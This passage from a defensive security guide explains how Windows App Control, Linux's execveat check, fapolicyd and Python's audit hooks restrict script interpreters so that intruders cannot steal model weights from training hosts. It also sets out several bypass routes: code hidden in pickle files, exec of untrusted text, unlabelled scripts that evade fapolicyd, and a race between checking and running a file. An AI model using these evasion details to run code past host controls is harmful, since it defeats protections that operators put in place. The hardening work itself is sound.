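5. Run a full training job, including a crash, a restart and a final checkpoint. It should finish without anyone putting a tool back.

If the second test fails, the team has removed a file but not its approval. If the fourth fails, the team should treat the tool as unwatched, even if its use appears in the logs. The team should repeat all five tests whenever it rebuilds the image, because a new package version can bring back removed tools.

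## Making Windows script hosts obey the policy

A team can't remove every interpreter, because administrators need some of them. Microsoft has changed several Windows interpreters to check each script against the allowlist before running it. Large training clusters mostly run Linux, but staff and administrators often work from Windows machines. An intruder who takes over an administrator's workstation may be able to log in to the servers from there.

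The allowlist here is Microsoft's App Control for Business, formerly Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC). Its policies cover scripts as well as programs unless the policy's author turns script enforcement off.

### How a script host checks a file

Microsoft calls these interpreters script hosts, and a host is "enlightened" if it consults App Control before running a script. Microsoft's *WldpCanExecuteFile function (wldp.h)* documents the newest form of the check, which needs a recent version of Windows 11:

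1. The host opens the script file.
2. It calls the function, passing the open file and an identifier for itself.
3. Windows compares the file with the active policies and returns one of three results: allowed, blocked, or allowed only in a sandbox.
4. The host runs the script normally, refuses it, or runs it with restrictions.

The host must keep the file open while it checks and runs the script, and must not reuse the result of the check for later runs. Otherwise an intruder could get one script approved and swap in another before the host runs it. The same interface lets a host check code that is only in memory.

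The fourth step is the weak point because App Control leaves it entirely to the host. Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)* warns that Windows logs a script as "blocked" whenever the policy doesn't allow it, even though the host may still run it in some form. An investigator therefore can't conclude from such an event that nothing ran.

A policy can approve a script by signature, hash or path, as it does a program. But the root certificate of a signed script must also be in the machine's store of trusted root certificates, which isn't required for programs. If a company signs with its own certificate, its programs may therefore start while its scripts don't.

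### What each host does

The same policy affects the built-in hosts very differently, and some change their behaviour even in audit mode, which is supposed to log problems without blocking anything.

| Host | Script the policy allows | Script the policy doesn't allow | Effect of audit mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerShell, running a file | Runs with the full language | Usually runs in Constrained Language Mode | Runs; version 7.4 and later log what enforcement would restrict |
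| PowerShell, at the prompt | Not applicable; typed commands are always constrained | Constrained | Can become constrained |
| `wscript` and `cscript` | Runs | Refuses | Logs the result |
| MSHTA and MSXML | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| `cmd`, running a batch file | Runs | Runs, but App Control checks the programs it starts | No direct control |
| Python and other hosts that don't check | Runs | Runs | No effect |

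`wscript` and `cscript` run older Windows scripts, typically in VBScript. MSHTA runs web pages as desktop programs, and MSXML is a library for XML documents, which can contain scripts. App Control has a separate allowlist for COM objects, which let Windows programs use each other's functions. That list still applies even if the policy turns off script enforcement.

The PowerShell prompt becomes constrained if a policy for ordinary programs is enforced and any active policy, even one in audit mode, has script enforcement on. A team that already enforces a policy without script checks may therefore restrict its administrators by accident when it adds a second policy in audit mode to try out those checks.

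Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about how PowerShell files run in audit mode. *How App Control works with PowerShell* says they run in full language mode with extra logging from version 7.4, but elsewhere Microsoft says that version runs them in constrained mode without raising errors. The practical result should be the same, since the script does its work and the log lists what enforcement would have blocked. Windows PowerShell 5.1, the version that comes with Windows, doesn't produce this log.

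### What Constrained Language Mode removes

PowerShell is dangerous partly because it gives scripts access to .NET, Microsoft's programming library, and through it to almost any function in Windows. Constrained Language Mode blocks most of that access but keeps the parts of PowerShell administrators use every day.

Microsoft lists just under a hundred .NET types (kinds of object) that a constrained script can use, mostly simple ones such as text, numbers, dates and network addresses. The script can call methods (an object's built-in functions) only on those types. It can't create objects of other types or convert values to them. It can also use only three COM objects: a dictionary, a file-system helper and a text-matching tool.

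Constrained mode also changes several commands. `Add-Type`, which normally compiles C# code from inside a script, can only load signed libraries. `New-Object` works only for the approved types. `Invoke-Expression`, which runs a string as PowerShell code much as Python's `exec` runs one as Python, still works, but the code runs in constrained mode. Scripts can't define classes, because a PowerShell class is in effect a new .NET type.

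These two scripts both list the computer's drives and their free space. The first works in constrained mode:

```powershell
Get-CimInstance Win32_LogicalDisk |
    Select-Object DeviceID, FreeSpace
```

The second fails:

```powershell
[System.IO.DriveInfo]::GetDrives() |
    Select-Object Name, AvailableFreeSpace
```

The first uses a standard Windows command and reads properties of the result. The second calls a method on `System.IO.DriveInfo`, which isn't an approved type, so PowerShell stops and reports that it supports method calls "only on core types in this language mode". Many failures are just as easy to fix, although Microsoft admits that it can be hard to tell why a script failed.

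Constrained mode restricts the language much more than access to data. Variables, loops and functions still work, and Windows' own commands keep complete access to system resources. A constrained script can therefore read any file its user can read, copy it elsewhere and start any approved program, including Python. The mode is useful against attack tools written in PowerShell, but it does not prevent a user from copying files they can read.

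### Why PowerShell keeps the two modes apart

A PowerShell session can contain both approved and unapproved code, so an unapproved script might use approved code to do things that constrained mode forbids. For example, if a signed file of helper functions included one that calls .NET freely, an unapproved script could bypass the restrictions by calling that function, if it were able to import it.

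The usual way to import another script is dot-sourcing, which runs the other file as if its text were pasted into the current one. Microsoft's *PowerShell Constrained Language mode and the Dot-Source Operator* (2018) shows that PowerShell blocks this when only one of the two scripts is approved. This keeps an unapproved script from importing functions from an approved one or adding functions to it. Modules, PowerShell's packages of functions, must also name each function they make available to other code, because a wildcard might expose one that the author meant to keep private.

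Microsoft's *PowerShell Constrained Language Mode* (2017) warns that a flaw in a trusted module could let a user bypass the restrictions and run any code in full language mode. A module therefore needs a security review as well as a signature before approval.

That post also explains why setting the mode by hand gives no protection. A user can put a session into constrained mode by changing one property, but can then open a new session to get the full language back. Some administrators set the mode everywhere with an undocumented environment variable that Microsoft had created for testing. Microsoft calls this unwise because an attacker can easily change the variable. The protection comes from the system-wide policy, which PowerShell detects at start-up and which also stops an intruder from bringing in a different, unrestricted shell.

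Microsoft recommends such policies for valuable systems because they restrict even administrators, and therefore intruders who have stolen an administrator's password. The team should sign the policy itself, since a local administrator can remove an unsigned one.

### What AMSI adds

The Antimalware Scan Interface (AMSI), which Microsoft introduced with Windows 10, lets a script host send code to the computer's antivirus scanner just before running it. The scanner looks for anything it recognises as malicious, and the host stops if the scanner finds something. PowerShell, `wscript` and `cscript` use AMSI, as does Microsoft Office, for macros.

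AMSI helps most with disguised code. Attackers often encode the harmful part of a script so that a scan of the file finds only meaningless characters. The script must decode that part before PowerShell can run it, and PowerShell also passes the decoded text to the scanner.

Antivirus software and allowlists also differ in which scripts they catch. A scanner will probably miss an intruder's new ten-line script that copies a folder to an outside server, while an App Control policy treats it as unapproved. The scanner does better when an approved script downloads text and runs it, because it can still examine the text after the policy has allowed the script.

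AMSI has three limits. It can scan only what a host sends it, and standard Python sends nothing. Like other antivirus tools, it can miss new or lightly altered code. It also works inside the process that runs the script, so code that controls that process may be able to interfere with it. Constrained Language Mode removes most of the functions a PowerShell script would need to do this, which is a good reason to use the two together. Microsoft likewise advises organisations to keep their antivirus after they adopt application control.

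### Batch files, Python and other hosts that don't check

App Control doesn't directly control batch files, the scripts that the Windows command prompt (`cmd.exe`) runs. It checks every program that a batch file starts, so unapproved programs stay blocked, but the batch file can use approved programs freely. Microsoft advises blocking `cmd.exe` where nobody needs it, or allowing it only when particular programs start it.

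Some 2026 builds of Windows 11 can also lock a batch file against changes while it runs. *Enable or Disable Enhanced Security and Performance for Batch and CMD files* says that when the file is locked and code integrity is on, Windows needs to validate its signature only once instead of at every statement. This seems to conflict with Microsoft's older statement that it doesn't control batch files directly, so a team should test what its own build does.

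Microsoft says that if a policy allows a script host that doesn't check the policy, it implicitly allows every script that host can run. It gives "many 3rd-party Java or Python engines" as examples and tells customers to ask each vendor whether its host works with App Control. App Control therefore doesn't restrict which scripts an allowed Python interpreter can run unless somebody adds the check through Python's own hooks.

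An administrator's workstation should not have Python if the administrator can manage without it. Microsoft's list of programs to block goes further and includes PowerShell and `wscript` for organisations that don't strictly need them. Researchers are harder to accommodate. Even Smart App Control, the consumer version of App Control, tends to cause too much friction on developers' machines because developers constantly handle unsigned code, according to text/plain's *Smart App Control* (2026). A researcher's workstation will usually keep Python, so it is safer to make sure the workstation can't read the weights.

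### AppLocker and the fault in Windows 11 24H2

Many organisations still use the older AppLocker because it fits their existing management systems. It can apply rules to scripts and puts unapproved PowerShell into constrained mode. But Microsoft now gives it only security fixes, and Microsoft's *AppLocker* describes it as an extra layer of defence, "not considered a defensible Windows security feature". Microsoft's *Script rules in AppLocker* shows that the default rules let local administrators run any script from anywhere, so they are a poor fit for administrator workstations.

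In Windows 11 24H2, AppLocker's control over PowerShell scripts stopped working. Patch My PC, which makes software for managing Windows updates, traced the fault in April 2025. PowerShell has no direct way to check whether AppLocker is enforcing a policy, so it used to create test scripts in a temporary folder and see whether AppLocker would restrict them. The 24H2 version called the newer App Control function first. On a machine with only AppLocker rules, that function returned "allowed", and PowerShell ran the script in full language mode without checking AppLocker.

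The fault was hard to notice because the PowerShell prompt still enforced the restrictions. An administrator who typed the standard two-line test there saw constrained mode and an error, but the same lines ran without restriction from a script file. Windows Server 2025 had the problem too. Patch My PC confirmed the cause by replacing one PowerShell library with the copy from the previous version of Windows, which restored the restrictions.

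Neowin's *Admins find Windows 11 24H2 PowerShell AppLocker/WDAC script enforcement broken for months* names both AppLocker and WDAC in its headline, as does BornCity's *Windows 11 24H2*. However, Patch My PC tested AppLocker, and it recommended moving to App Control as the long-term solution.

Whether a machine has the fix depends on which PowerShell it runs:

- For PowerShell 7, which users install separately, the release notes list a repair in versions 7.4.10 and 7.5.1. Neowin also reports it in a preview of 7.6.
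- For the built-in Windows PowerShell 5.1, the security update of May 2025 seems to have fixed the fault. Patch My PC found that the App Control function now returned the "sandbox" result for restricted scripts, which PowerShell turns into constrained mode.

The evidence for the built-in version comes from an outside company's testing, and Patch My PC still advised organisations to treat AppLocker's script control on 24H2 as unreliable. A machine can have both versions of PowerShell, so updating one doesn't prove the other is safe. Anyone who still depends on AppLocker should test each version by running a script file in it.

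### Audit, sign, enforce

The team should start with a small pilot group and a policy in audit mode. CloudInfra's *Configure App Control for Business In Intune* recommends this order and lists the program events to look for, 3076 in audit mode and 3077 under enforcement. Script events go to a separate log, "AppLocker – MSI and Script", even when the policy comes from App Control. The pilot machines should have PowerShell 7.4 or later, and the trial should last at least a month to catch monthly jobs. MSHTA stops working even in audit mode, so an old internal tool that depends on it may fail for the pilot group on the first day.

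Next, the team sorts the scripts found in the log. Many need only small changes to run in constrained mode, and these are best left unsigned, because each signed script adds to the code that runs with full powers. The team should review the rest, sign them through its signing process for research code, and add the signing certificate to the policy. A path rule is quicker to write, but it approves anything placed in the folder.

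Enforcement should then expand one group at a time. On Windows 11 versions before 24H2, machines with memory integrity need a restart to activate a new signed base policy, according to Microsoft's *Deploy App Control policies using script*.

Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) sets out further PowerShell controls in levels. The first is a list of approved, signed scripts with central logging. The second limits PowerShell to users whose work requires it, and the third gives users custom connections that offer only part of its functions. Microsoft's version of the third is Just Enough Administration, which lets an administrator connect to a server and run only a short list of commands, such as restarting one service, with no scripting language and no direct access to files. This is a much tighter limit than constrained mode for a server that holds something valuable.

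### What usually breaks

Signing only some of a group of scripts often causes trouble, because PowerShell then refuses to let them import each other. If one script needs the full language, the team should review and sign them all. The exception is a user's PowerShell profile, a script that runs whenever PowerShell starts. PowerShell loads the profile into the constrained prompt, so a signed profile fails because its language mode differs from the prompt's, and an unsigned one fails if it uses anything that constrained mode forbids. Microsoft's only solution is to keep profiles simple and unsigned.

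Modules that use wildcards to list their functions won't load. Modules with no list load, but none of their functions are available, so the script that uses them can appear to be at fault.

Script enforcement can also disrupt legitimate scripts. *AppLocker script enforcement rules blocking legitimate internal administrative PowerShell scripts* (Dejong, 2026) described a helpdesk whose login scripts stopped working because they were on a network share instead of in the approved folder. Microsoft tells customers to add a rule for Defender for Endpoint's scripts because some of the product's features don't work as expected without one. It recommends approving the scripts by publisher and recording who requested each exception and when it should expire.

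### Testing a workstation

The test that exposed the AppLocker fault works for App Control as well. It consists of two harmless lines:

```powershell
$ExecutionContext.SessionState.LanguageMode
[System.Console]::WriteLine("Hello")
```

The team should run them on an ordinary workstation with the enforced policy, once for each installed version of PowerShell, and compare the results with this table:

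| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Type both lines at the prompt | `ConstrainedLanguage`, then an error |
| Run them from an unsigned file | The same, or PowerShell refuses the file |
| Run them from a file signed with an approved certificate | `FullLanguage`, then `Hello` |
| Change one character of the signed file and run it again | Constrained or refused |
| Run a harmless unsigned VBScript file with `wscript`, then `cscript` | Both refuse |
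| Open a harmless HTML application | Windows blocks it |
| Run a one-line Python script | Fails only if the policy blocks Python or somebody has added a check |

If the Python script runs, the policy is not checking that interpreter's scripts, and the team should either remove Python from the workstation or record it as an open gap. The tests are worth repeating after every Windows feature update and PowerShell upgrade, even when the release notes don't mention script control.

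## Making Linux interpreters ask before running a script

Linux 6.14, released in March 2025, added its own version of the Windows script check. An interpreter can check with the kernel whether a script would be allowed to execute, and two flags determine whether the interpreter must enforce the result. The kernel support is finished, but the check has no effect until interpreters are modified to use it.

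### How the check works

`AT_EXECVE_CHECK` is an option for `execveat`, a system call that starts programs. With this option, the kernel makes the same checks as for a real execution and returns the result without running the file. An interpreter uses it to check a file it has opened before running it.

The Linux kernel documentation implies this order for an enlightened interpreter:

1. Open the script once.
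2. Pass the open file to execveat with the new option.
3. Receive zero if execution would be allowed, or an error if it wouldn't.
4. Look at the two flags to see whether the answer is binding.
5. Read the script from the same open file and run it.

As on Windows, the interpreter should pass the open file rather than its path, so nobody can swap in another file after the check.

The result of the kernel's check depends on the file's execute permission, on mount options such as `noexec` (which bars execution from a whole file system) and on security modules such as SELinux or the integrity system IMA. Salaün (2024), in *[RFC PATCH v19 1/5] exec*, explained why existing calls weren't enough. The usual call for testing permissions, faccessat, skips the security modules' checks. Plain execveat would execute the file rather than just check it, so `python script.sh` might start Bash.

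### Two flags that tell interpreters to obey

Every Linux process carries a group of settings called securebits, and release 6.14 added two for interpreters.

When `SECBIT_EXEC_RESTRICT_FILE` is set, an interpreter should run only files that pass the check. When `SECBIT_EXEC_DENY_INTERACTIVE` is set, it should refuse code typed at a prompt or given on the command line, and accept code from standard input only if it comes from a file that passes the check. A Python interpreter that supports these flags could therefore accept `python < script.py`, where it can check the file behind the input. It would refuse `cat script.py | python`, because it receives only a pipe and can't reliably determine where the text came from.

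Salaün's *security*, the patch that added the flags, lets a process set them without administrator rights, and its child processes inherit them. Each flag has a lock that stops anyone from turning it off later. The kernel documentation recommends using the locks everywhere except in test environments.

The two flags give four combinations:

| Restrict files | Deny interactive | What an enlightened interpreter does | Threat it suits |
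|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Runs everything, but still makes the check | None: the team trusts all users and code |
| On | Off | Runs only files that pass; accepts typed code | A trusted user who runs a malicious script by accident |
| Off | On | Runs any script file; refuses typed code | Typed code on a service whose scripts another system already verifies |
| On | On | Runs only files that pass; refuses typed code | Malicious scripts run by untrusted users, on a system with trusted code |

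The first combination is the default and works much like audit mode on Windows. The interpreter ignores the results of its checks, but an administrator can log them to find the scripts that would fail. The third combination is for a team that hasn't yet given its legitimate scripts execute permission.

### A training service and a login session

Suppose a cluster runs its training jobs under a service account. The team puts approved code in `/opt/train` on a read-only file system. It mounts `/tmp` and the data and checkpoint folders as writable but `noexec`. A small launcher sets both flags, locks them and starts the job's launch script. The shell inherits the flags from the launcher and passes them on to Python.

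If the shell and Python are both enlightened, `python /opt/train/train.py` runs as usual. `python /tmp/new.py` fails because `/tmp` doesn't allow execution, and `python -c` followed by a line of code fails because the code doesn't come from a file. An intruder who can start commands under the service account can't add a script to `/opt/train` either.

An intruder could still hide code in a pickle checkpoint, which Python opens as data, or feed text to an approved script that calls `exec`. Salaün listed this limit in his 2024 talk, saying that approved scripts have to handle untrusted input safely themselves.

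A researcher's login session needs different settings because researchers type code all day. The second combination fits best. It would stop a careless `sh /tmp/*.sh`, which runs a script from a shared folder.

This combination would do little against an intruder who has taken over the researcher's account. The intruder could type code at the Python prompt, including a line that opens an unapproved file and passes its text to `exec`. If the home folder allows both writing and execution, they could also give their own script execute permission. The kernel documentation recommends this combination for users who are trusted "and not fooled", so it shouldn't be relied on to protect the weights from a login session. It is better to keep those sessions off hosts that read the weights.

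A team also needs a way to set the flags. One possible way is the `SecureBits` setting in systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux distributions. The website Linux Audit describes this setting in its guide to hardening services. The team should test whether its version of systemd accepts the two new flags. If it doesn't, a short launcher program can set them, as the `set-exec` sample in the kernel's source code shows.

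### Why the check is separate from enforcement

The idea comes from CLIP OS, a hardened Linux system from ANSSI, the French government's cybersecurity agency. Its developers added a flag called `O_MAYEXEC`, which an interpreter set when opening a file to run. The kernel could then refuse to open the file. CLIP OS used this flag for more than a decade, with modified versions of Bash, Perl, Python, Java and other interpreters.

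The change was small, but getting it into standard Linux took years. Salaün posted the first version in December 2018 and the twenty-third exactly six years later. In between, he tried an option for opening files, another for faccessat, a new system call named trusted_for and a new mode for the access call. Corbet (2020), in *From O_MAYEXEC to trusted_for()*, wrote that Salaün had "struggled to find an acceptable home for this feature".

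By default, trusted_for did nothing. According to the Linux news site LWN, an administrator could use a system-wide setting to make it check for `noexec`, execute permission or both. Torvalds (2022), in *[GIT PULL] Add trusted_for(2) (was O_MAYEXEC)* refused to merge it, calling it a "completely random interface with no semantics". Another message in the discussion proposed letting programs test the policy that the kernel applies to execve. The final design does this, so the kernel developers didn't need a second definition of an executable file.

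Developers and administrators may need to write and run their own scripts, while many system services never do. A single system-wide setting for whether interpreters must obey the check can't suit both on the same machine, but flags set for each process can. In his cover letter for the final series, *Script execution control (was O_MAYEXEC)* (2024), Salaün adds that hardened systems may otherwise have to install two copies of an interpreter, one restricted and one not. With the flags, the same copy of Python can be strict in a training service and permissive in a login session.

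Separating the check from its enforcement also makes the check easier to introduce. Many working scripts have no execute permission and would break if an interpreter suddenly required it. Interpreters can now start checking years before anyone enforces the result. An earlier draft had a flag that controlled whether interpreters should check at all, but in the final version they should always check.

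### What the check assumes

The flags only affect interpreters written to follow them. A version of Perl that ignores them will run any script it can read, even with both flags locked. The binary allowlist still has to keep out unapproved interpreters, and the team has to remove approved ones that don't make the check.

Interpreters also have to check more than the main script. An interpreter that checks only `train.py` could still import an intruder's module. Compiled libraries need checking too, because an intruder can load one through `LD_PRELOAD`. Salaün therefore lists the standard C library as the first thing to change and script interpreters as the second.

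Python modules don't normally have execute permission, so if the interpreter checks libraries, a PyTorch job that imports a thousand modules would fail at the first one. Someone would have to mark them all executable, which is easy while building the image but very tedious on a live host.

The check is also nearly useless if the same user can write a file and execute it. On a host where the kernel checks only permissions, an intruder can write a script, make it executable and pass. The team therefore needs a write-xor-execute policy, under which a user can write to a file or execute it but never both. In the training example, the read-only code folder and the `noexec` data folders enforce this policy.

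An intruder could try to get around the check by copying a script into an executable file that exists only in memory. Salaün argues in his cover letter that an intruder who can do this is already running code, so it's "too late for script execution control to help". That is reasonable for a general-purpose system, where the aim is to make the first foothold harder to gain. On a training host, though, the training process itself may be the first foothold, and from there only confinement helps.

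### The dispute over O_DENY_WRITE

An interpreter that follows the five steps correctly still has a small gap, because another process might change the script after the kernel checks it but before the interpreter reads it. Keeping the file open doesn't prevent this if the other process edits the file in place. The kernel blocks writes to a program's file when it executes the program directly, but not to a script that an interpreter has opened.

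Reading the script before checking it doesn't help, because an intruder could let the interpreter read the malicious text and then restore the approved text before the check.

In August 2025 Salaün, in *[RFC PATCH v1 0/2] Add O_DENY_WRITE (complement AT_EXECVE_CHECK)*, proposed closing the gap with a new flag, `O_DENY_WRITE`. An interpreter would open the script with this flag, and nobody could write to the file until the interpreter closed it. He meant the flag mainly for ordinary distributions without a write-xor-execute policy.

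Christian Brauner, who maintains the kernel's file system layer, refused, saying that the work belonged in the interpreters and that a flag making arbitrary files unwritable would let people block each other's work and break existing programs. In a second branch of the discussion, *[RFC PATCH v1 1/2] fs* (2025), Google's Jann Horn warned that an ordinary user might, for example, stop an administrator from updating a configuration file. Linux had removed a similar option long ago because attackers could abuse it in this way. Salaün accepted the objection but asked how an interpreter could get the same guarantee on its own.

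Aleksa Sarai, an engineer at SUSE, suggested that interpreters map the script into memory as a private copy. Andy Lutomirski, another kernel developer, tried this and found that a later write to the file still showed up in the copy. Serge Hallyn's first test seemed to show the opposite, but Horn pointed out that Python hadn't yet written the change to the file. Hallyn repeated the test in C and got Lutomirski's result. A private mapping therefore doesn't protect the interpreter from later changes to the file. Sarai also mentioned file systems that make verified files read-only, which does work because nobody can change the script.

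Roberto Sassu of Huawei was more interested in detection. IMA can keep a list of the files it has measured, and it records a violation if somebody opens one for writing while it is in use. A remote machine that inspects the list can then detect that the interpreter may have read something other than what IMA measured. But Sassu found that an intruder could evade this too, by opening the file for writing before the check. IMA misses this because it was designed on the assumption that the kernel blocks writers during execution. Sassu proposed an extra test for this case. His method would report a changed script but would not stop it from running.

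Lutomirski suggested a snapshot that would keep the checked contents even if somebody changed the file. Salaün called this the best solution but thought each file system would have to support it. Lutomirski also doubted that any sensible security policy needed `O_DENY_WRITE`, since nobody can change a file between the check and the run on a host where code is read-only. He also objected that the check doesn't tell the kernel which language the interpreter expects. Somebody could run an approved Python file with Bash, and it might do something different. Salaün answered that the check is only meant to test whether the kernel would execute the file.

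By the end of the thread, Salaün described `O_DENY_WRITE` as abandoned. The kernel documentation for Linux 7.2, in an August 2026 copy, doesn't mention it, and its guidance for administrators is still to rely on a write-xor-execute policy. This is tolerable for a weight-reading host, because if approved code sits on a file system that no job can write to, the intruder can't change it between the check and the read. If a team lets researchers edit code in place on such a host, this race is possible, but the much larger problem is that researchers can run whatever they write.

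### What fapolicyd can do with unchanged interpreters

Administrators can control scripts without waiting for new interpreters. fapolicyd, a background program that comes with Red Hat Enterprise Linux and Fedora, decides whether programs may open or execute files. It uses fanotify, a kernel interface that holds each request until fapolicyd allows or denies it. Python needs no changes because it has to open a script before running it.

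fapolicyd keeps a list of trusted files. It takes most of them from the system's package database, and an administrator can add others, such as a release of training code. Under the usual rules a program can open a Python file only if the file is on the list. The team should set fapolicyd to compare SHA-256 hashes, since the weaker settings may accept a changed file with the right path or size.

To apply such a rule, fapolicyd must identify Python files, which it does mainly by their contents. It looks for a first line that names Python, typical `import` statements, or the opening bytes of a compiled module. If it finds none of these, it relies on libmagic, the library behind the `file` command. An administrator can run `fapolicyd-cli --ftype` on a file to see which type fapolicyd assigns to it.

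This works well for ordinary scripts but fails in several ways:

- A short script without a first line or any telltale statements can look like plain text, which the usual rules let every program open. Python will run it anyway. An intruder can easily write such a file on purpose.
- Python can import modules from a zip archive, which fapolicyd sees as an archive.
- Bytecode from a new Python version may not match the patterns that an older libmagic knows.
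- Code that someone types, pipes in or passes with `-c` never appears as a Python file. Nor does code in a pickle checkpoint.
- fapolicyd watches only the types of file system in its configuration. Training clusters often keep code on a network file system, so the team has to make sure that it is included.
- The usual rules are more lenient with shell scripts than with Python.

A team can avoid guessing file types by basing the rule on the program. For example, a rule could stop Python from opening any untrusted file outside the data and checkpoint folders. A script hidden in one of those folders would still run.

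fapolicyd can't tell why a program opens a file. Its usual rule for Python files therefore also stops a text editor from opening an untrusted script, which makes the machine very awkward for writing code. This matters little on a training host where nobody should be writing code anyway. Another weakness is that the checks stop if fapolicyd stops, so the team should raise an alert whenever that happens.

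An enlightened interpreter would do better than fapolicyd on most of these points, because it can detect when it is about to run a file. But fapolicyd is available now, and on a host with a fixed set of training scripts it would stop most casual use of `python /tmp/new.py`.

### Which interpreters make the check

The known changes to interpreters and loaders mostly involve older or experimental versions of the idea:

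| Software | What developers have changed |
|---|---|
| Bash, Perl, Java, Wine and BusyBox's shell in CLIP OS | Patches for the older `O_MAYEXEC` flag |
| The C library in ChromeOS | Its own test for `noexec`, which leaves out security modules and system logs |
| Python | A proof of concept in a separate restricted build, for an earlier version of the patches |
| `inc`, a toy interpreter in the kernel's source code | The new check and both flags |

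None of these is a standard shell, loader or interpreter with the new check. In the summary of an August 2025 talk, Salaün (2025) still listed changes to interpreters among the next steps, along with simpler ways for users to turn on the restrictions. The 2026 kernel documentation gives only the toy interpreter as an example. Some distribution may have added the check to its shell or C library since then without much publicity. Unless a test on the host shows otherwise, it's safest to assume that the installed versions don't make the check.

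### Testing a host

An administrator can see whether an interpreter makes the check by recording its system calls:

```sh
strace -f -e trace=execveat python3 train.py
```

An enlightened Python should call `execveat` with `AT_EXECVE_CHECK` for the script and for each module it imports. Older versions of `strace` may print the option as `0x10000`. If the trace doesn't show this call, the two flags have no effect on that interpreter.

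The next test uses two harmless scripts. `marked.py` has a first line that names Python, followed by `print("ran")`. `plain.py` contains only the `print` line. The team should put both in a writable `noexec` folder on a copy of the training host, with an approved copy of `marked.py` in the read-only code folder. It should then try each row of the table, once for every protection it relies on:

| Test | Enlightened Python, both flags on | Unchanged Python with fapolicyd |
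|---|---|---|
| Run the approved copy with `python3` | Runs | Runs |
| Run the unapproved `marked.py` with `python3` | Refuses | Refuses |
| Run `plain.py` with `python3` | Refuses | Probably runs |
| Import `plain.py` from an approved script | Refuses | Probably runs |
| Pass the `print` line with `-c` | Refuses | Runs |
| Pipe the `print` line into `python3` | Refuses | Runs |
| Edit the approved copy from the job's account | The file system refuses | The file system refuses |

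If `plain.py` runs under an enlightened Python, the process probably didn't inherit the flags. The team should run the test both by hand and through the real scheduler, because a job that bypasses the launcher won't inherit them. It should also repeat the tests with a shell script and with every other interpreter on the image, since an intruder needs only one interpreter that runs scripts without checking first.

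## Restricting and auditing Python itself

Standard Python runs scripts without checking with the Linux kernel that they are allowed, but since version 3.8 it has had two hooks where a team can add its own checks. Dower proposed both in PEP 578, and neither does anything until someone supplies a function for it. Python calls an audit hook before notable operations, such as importing a module or connecting to another machine. It uses the verified open hook to open files that it will run as code.

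Dower argued for the hooks on the grounds that monitoring from outside Python gives too little detail. The operating system can report that a program opened a network port, but not which part of the program opened it or why. Outside monitoring can also miss an action completely. If a company logs every use of the download tool `curl`, the log won't include a script that fetches the same file with Python's `urlretrieve`.

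### What each hook can do

An audit hook receives an event's name and some details. In an example from Reedy (2019), compiling the text `a = 1` produces a `compile` event with that text attached. The hook can record the event, raise an error that stops the operation, or end the process. Python offers no way to remove a hook after it is added. The *Audit events table* for Python 3.14 lists more than 150 events.

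The open hook works through `io.open_code`, which by default just opens a file for reading. A team can replace that behaviour with a handler written in C. According to Python's *File objects*, a process can have only one such handler and can't replace it later.

The handler can read the whole file into memory, compare a hash of those bytes with a list of approved hashes, and return the copy instead of the file itself. Python then runs exactly the bytes that passed, even if the file is edited later. This closes the race that `O_DENY_WRITE` was meant to close, provided that the handler checks the copy in memory and not the file on disk.

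### One short script, event by event

Suppose `job.py` contains these lines:

```python
import ctypes, pickle, socket
import helper
exec("x = 2 + 2")
state = pickle.load(open("state.pkl", "rb"))
ctypes.CDLL("./fast.so")
socket.create_connection(("10.0.0.5", 443))
```

The table gives the main events in order, leaving out minor ones such as directory listings.

| Step | Audit events | Does the open hook get the code? |
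|---|---|---|
| Python starts `job.py` | `cpython.run_file`, `open`, `compile`, `exec` | Depends on the launcher |
| Lines 1 and 2, for each new module written in Python | `import`, `open`, `compile`, `exec` | Yes |
| Line 3 | `compile`, `exec` | No |
| Line 4 | `open`, then `pickle.find_class` for each function or class the file names | No |
| Line 5 | `ctypes.dlopen` | No |
| Line 6 | `socket.getaddrinfo`, `socket.__new__`, `socket.connect` | No code involved |

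If Python has cached bytecode for a module, the log shows `marshal.loads` in place of `compile`. The first row needs care because the standard launcher appears to open the main script with an ordinary read, although PEP 578 says that everything that runs code from a file should use `io.open_code`. A custom launcher should therefore pass the main script through the hook itself, since that is the file an intruder is most likely to supply.

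Line 3 shows the gap that PEP 578 points out. `exec`, `eval` and `compile` take text that is already in memory, so the open hook has no file to check. Dower proposes using both hooks together, because the `compile` event carries the text. A hook could refuse any text that isn't on an approved list, but some legitimate code generates new text on every run, so the list would never be complete.

Pickle files bypass the open hook by design. Dower classed them as data, like XML and YAML files, in which running code is usually malicious, and gave pickle its own event, `pickle.find_class`, instead. Python raises this event in the standard lookup function, so a program that substitutes its own lookup doesn't raise it unless the author adds it. PyTorch's restricted loader looks names up in its own dictionary, so it probably never raises the event.

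### Why the hooks don't make a sandbox

According to Dower, the many attempts to build a sandbox inside CPython, the standard version of Python, have all failed. Such a sandbox would block the dangerous events and let untrusted code do everything else.

Sandboxing Python is difficult because Python itself needs the dangerous functions. If a sandbox removes the function that turns text into bytecode, Python can no longer import modules from source. If the sandbox keeps the function for imports but hides it from other code, untrusted code can still reach it in many indirect ways, because a Python program can inspect almost any object it can access. There is also no general way to tell whether a given call is safe.

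Audit hooks have the same problem. Stinner (2021), a Python developer, wrote that Python's security team received several reports of bypasses because of a challenge based on audit hooks in a 2021 hacking contest, AntCTF x D^3CTF. He called the events a "deny list", on which any missing operation is a way through. Some omissions lasted for years. Python's *audit events* documentation did not list an event for `_posixsubprocess.fork_exec`, an internal function that starts other programs, until Python 3.14.

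The developers responded to the contest by correcting the documentation. *Clarify in docs that sys.addaudithook is not for sandboxes* (Dower, 2022) added a warning that audit hooks are mainly for collecting information.

Dower ranks detection above prevention, partly because an attacker who is blocked will switch to a method that is harder to notice. I expect few defenders would disagree for most break-ins, but the theft of weights can't be undone. On a host that reads weights, a log is useful only if someone can act on it before the copy finishes, which depends mostly on how fast data can leave over the network.

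### Why the hooks belong in C

An audit hook written in Python takes two lines to add, which makes it handy for debugging, but it gives almost no protection against hostile code. Dower (2021) doesn't count bypasses of such hooks as security bugs, but does count a bypass as one if the hook was installed before Python initialised and no earlier event gave warning of the bypass.

Timing is one reason for the difference. A hook added in `train.py` takes effect only when Python reaches the line that adds it, after any start-up files in site-packages have run. The malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 would have finished its first steps by then. A hook written in C can be in place before Python runs any code.

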